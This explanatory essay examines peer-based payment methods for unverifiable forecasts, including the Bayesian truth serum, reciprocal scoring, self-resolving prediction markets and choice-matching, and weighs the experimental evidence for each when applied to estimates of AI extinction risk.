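Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking people which names and terms they recognised, a third of which were made up. In the first experiment, some of the 133 participants could earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The truth-serum groups were told that the scoring rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had published the method in *Science*. The top-scoring third of these participants won $25 each. In the second experiment, 117 students saw their earnings after each item, and the reward for claiming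 to recognise one was 25 cents.

The table shows the percentage of made-up items that people claimed to recognise.

| Experiment | Reward for claiming | Without truth serum | With truth serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 20 | 14 |
| First | 10 cents | 42 | 14 |
| Second | None | 24 | 13 |
| Second | 25 cents | 55 | 16 |

People in the first experiment saw no scores until the end, so they can only have been responding to what the experimenters told them. To test the formula on its own, Weaver and Prelec ran a third experiment in which they told 27 people nothing about honesty and showed them what each answer earned, using payments taken from the second experiment. These people claimed to recognise 19% of the made-up items, and did so less often as the survey went on. They therefore seem to have learned from the payments, but only over 60 questions with immediate feedback, which a researcher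 who gives one forecast of extinction doesn't get.

Lehmann calls the promise "the intimidation method" and argues that most tests of the truth serum are tests of the promise. The promise would work just as well if the organiser never calculated a score. Frank and colleagues (2017) had people report the results of coin flips and dice rolls, and paid more for some results than others. The promise reduced cheating, but showing people their scores reduced it little further.

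The promise may also be false, since honesty pays best only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold. The Pittsburgh students who never saw the binarized rule were told something similar, but whether it was true didn't depend on what the other students did. Lehmann worries that respondents who catch researchers making false promises will stop trusting them.

The promise does not always change answers, either. Schoenegger's *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge* (2021) proposed using the truth serum for questions in philosophy and found that it changed answers to four of seven questions. A follow-up with different questions, Schoenegger and Verheyen's *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, found no significant effect.

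### Predicting another team's forecast

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a method that is easier to explain and works with numerical forecasts. They divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that cannot communicate, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

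Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other could converge on a careless answer as well as a careful one. In Karger and colleagues' example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three agree. Whichever number the other two choose, the third does best to choose it too. But if they all know that one of them always does the serious work, the others must do it as well to win.

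This solution assumes that people who work hard on a forecast expect others who do the same to reach the same answer. That may be reasonable for oil prices, but not for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks on the subject, and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100.

People find the dishonest solutions when they are easy to see. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment on Mechanical Turk in which people repeatedly played a simple game that paid them according to each other's reports. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while people paid a flat fee were more honest.

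### Did it match scoring by outcomes?

Karger and colleagues tested their method in June 2021 on ten questions that would have answers by the end of the month, such as the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. In one group, prizes of $100 each went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In another, the prizes went to the five closest to the actual outcomes, and in the third, to five people drawn at random.

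The table shows errors relative to the random-prize group's average, in standard deviations. Lower numbers mean greater accuracy. The first column uses only each person's middle estimate, and the second uses the whole range of outcomes they considered plausible.

| Group | Middle estimate | Whole range | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prize | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Prize for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
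| Prize for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Prizes for matching the panel worked as well as prizes for matching the outcome on the first measure and slightly less well on the second. Both groups did clearly better than the random-prize group. But the random-prize group was told to answer as if friends had asked for an opinion, while the panel group was told that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win. Some of the improvement may have come from that advice rather than the prizes.

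The test was also easier than a forecast of extinction would be. The superforecasters competed for prizes based on what happened, which gave the panel a reason to be accurate. As Lehmann points out, ordinary people probably assumed that the panel knew better than they did, so they had little reason to set aside their own views. Two equally skilled teams trying to predict each other might behave differently.

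Lehmann also cites a 2025 study of low-probability events by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues. People forecast more accurately when they were scored against a combination of others' forecasts than when they were just asked, and about as accurately as when they were scored against outcomes. That is encouraging for forecasts of rare disasters, though again the researchers could check accuracy only for events with a known result.

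In a second study, Karger and colleagues used two teams of experienced forecasters to estimate how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. However, the method rewards agreement, and agreement didn't prevent a large shared error. In August 2020 the forecasters' median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and they gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By late September 2021 the count had reached almost 317,000.

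### Markets that settle on a later forecast

A market can also pay forecasters when no one can check the outcome. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) have people make forecasts one after another. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, and it pays all but a few participants according to how close their forecasts were to the final one.

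The formula is a logarithmic scoring rule with the final forecast in place of the outcome, so people do best by reporting what they expect the final forecast to be. If the last forecaster is honest and knows everything an earlier forecaster knows and more, the earlier forecaster's expectation equals their own belief. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance, and expects the last forecaster to have seen a test result. They think there is a one in four chance that the result will lead to a forecast of 28%, and a three in four chance that it will lead to 4%. The weighted average is 10%. Someone who expected a better-informed person to give a higher figure on average should already have raised their own.

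Such a market would also let people trade on distant events without locking up their money for decades. The danger is a bubble, in which everyone forecasts a high number because they expect the next person to do the same.

The experiments so far are small or artificial. In a 2020 trial by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, people used play money to trade on the share of black balls in an urn. Markets that settled on their own closing price were as accurate as ordinary ones, but Lehmann points out that many participants failed a comprehension check and may not have noticed the difference between the two kinds of market. In an earlier experiment with 78 people, three kinds of self-settling market did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and none did better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Lehmann suggests trying these markets on existing play-money sites, where experienced traders might find ways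 to exploit them.

### What if the minority is right?

Suppose a researcher believes that AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and expects a panel's median to be 2%. If reciprocal scoring starts with a $100 prize and deducts one cent times the square of the gap, in percentage points, between the report and the median, the researcher expects to lose $14.44 by reporting 40% and nothing by reporting 2%. In Karger and colleagues' model, people care about both the truth and the prize, so they report a weighted average of their own estimate and the one they expect from others. A researcher who cares about the two equally reports 21%. If a larger prize makes the money matter three times as much as the truth, the researcher reports 11.5%, which is a less honest answer.

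Karger and colleagues recommend using large teams to deal with private information. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only about a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But the median moves only if enough of the team finds the article convincing. Many arguments about AI risk have been public for years, and sceptics have read them without being convinced.

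The truth serum has a similar problem. It can reward a minority answer that is more common than people predicted, but it relies on everyone treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An employee who has seen a secret test result knows their opinion is unusual. They may expect to lose money by answering honestly, because they think fewer people will share their answer than the group predicts.

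Forecasters in the minority do better in a self-settling market if they can persuade others. Someone who raises the forecast from 5% to 40% profits if later participants agree before the market closes, but loses if they agree only years later, despite having been right.

The organiser's choice of panel determines which view is in the minority. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, the median AI expert's estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's. Anyone who knew both estimates and was paid to match one group could simply report that group's number. Choosing panel members by their forecasting record wouldn't resolve which group to use, since people's accuracy on the tournament's early questions was unrelated to how much they worried about 2100.

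*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) nevertheless recommends adding reciprocal scoring to ordinary accuracy scores for forecasts of existential risk. The tournament also asked people separately what they themselves believed, which let dissenters say what they thought, but again no money depended on their answers.

Another method, choice-matching, asks people both the question nobody can check and a second question that will soon have an answer. Their pay depends partly on how well everyone who shared their first answer does on the second. Suppose pessimists about AI give some event next year a 60% chance and sceptics give it 40%. Under the quadratic rule, a pessimist who pretended to be a sceptic would expect the group's part of the payment to be 4 cents lower on the dollar. If both sides gave the event the same chance, pretending would cost nothing. A correct minority could therefore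 earn money this way only if the two sides disagreed about something in the near future, and pessimists and sceptics rarely do.

### What the money pays for

The clearest evidence that peer-based payment changes behaviour comes from a 2025 experiment on effort by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, which Lehmann describes. People had to guess which of two boxes the experimenters had picked, and could do extra, unpaid tasks to see marbles drawn from that box. Those who won money for a correct guess did the most extra tasks, those who bet on other people's guesses did fewer, and those on a flat fee did the fewest. People who put in more effort guessed more accurately. The experimenters explained the payments in full and never hinted that honesty was best, so such a hint can't explain the result.

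Evidence on honesty is more mixed. After the COVID-19 study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who answered an anonymous survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. When asked why, seven people said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

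Peer-based payment rewards people for working hard and for reporting honestly as long as they expect their peers to see things the same way. It would give Hubinger a reason to look for more evidence that a panel would also find convincing, but also a reason to leave out of his estimate any judgment the panel doesn't share.
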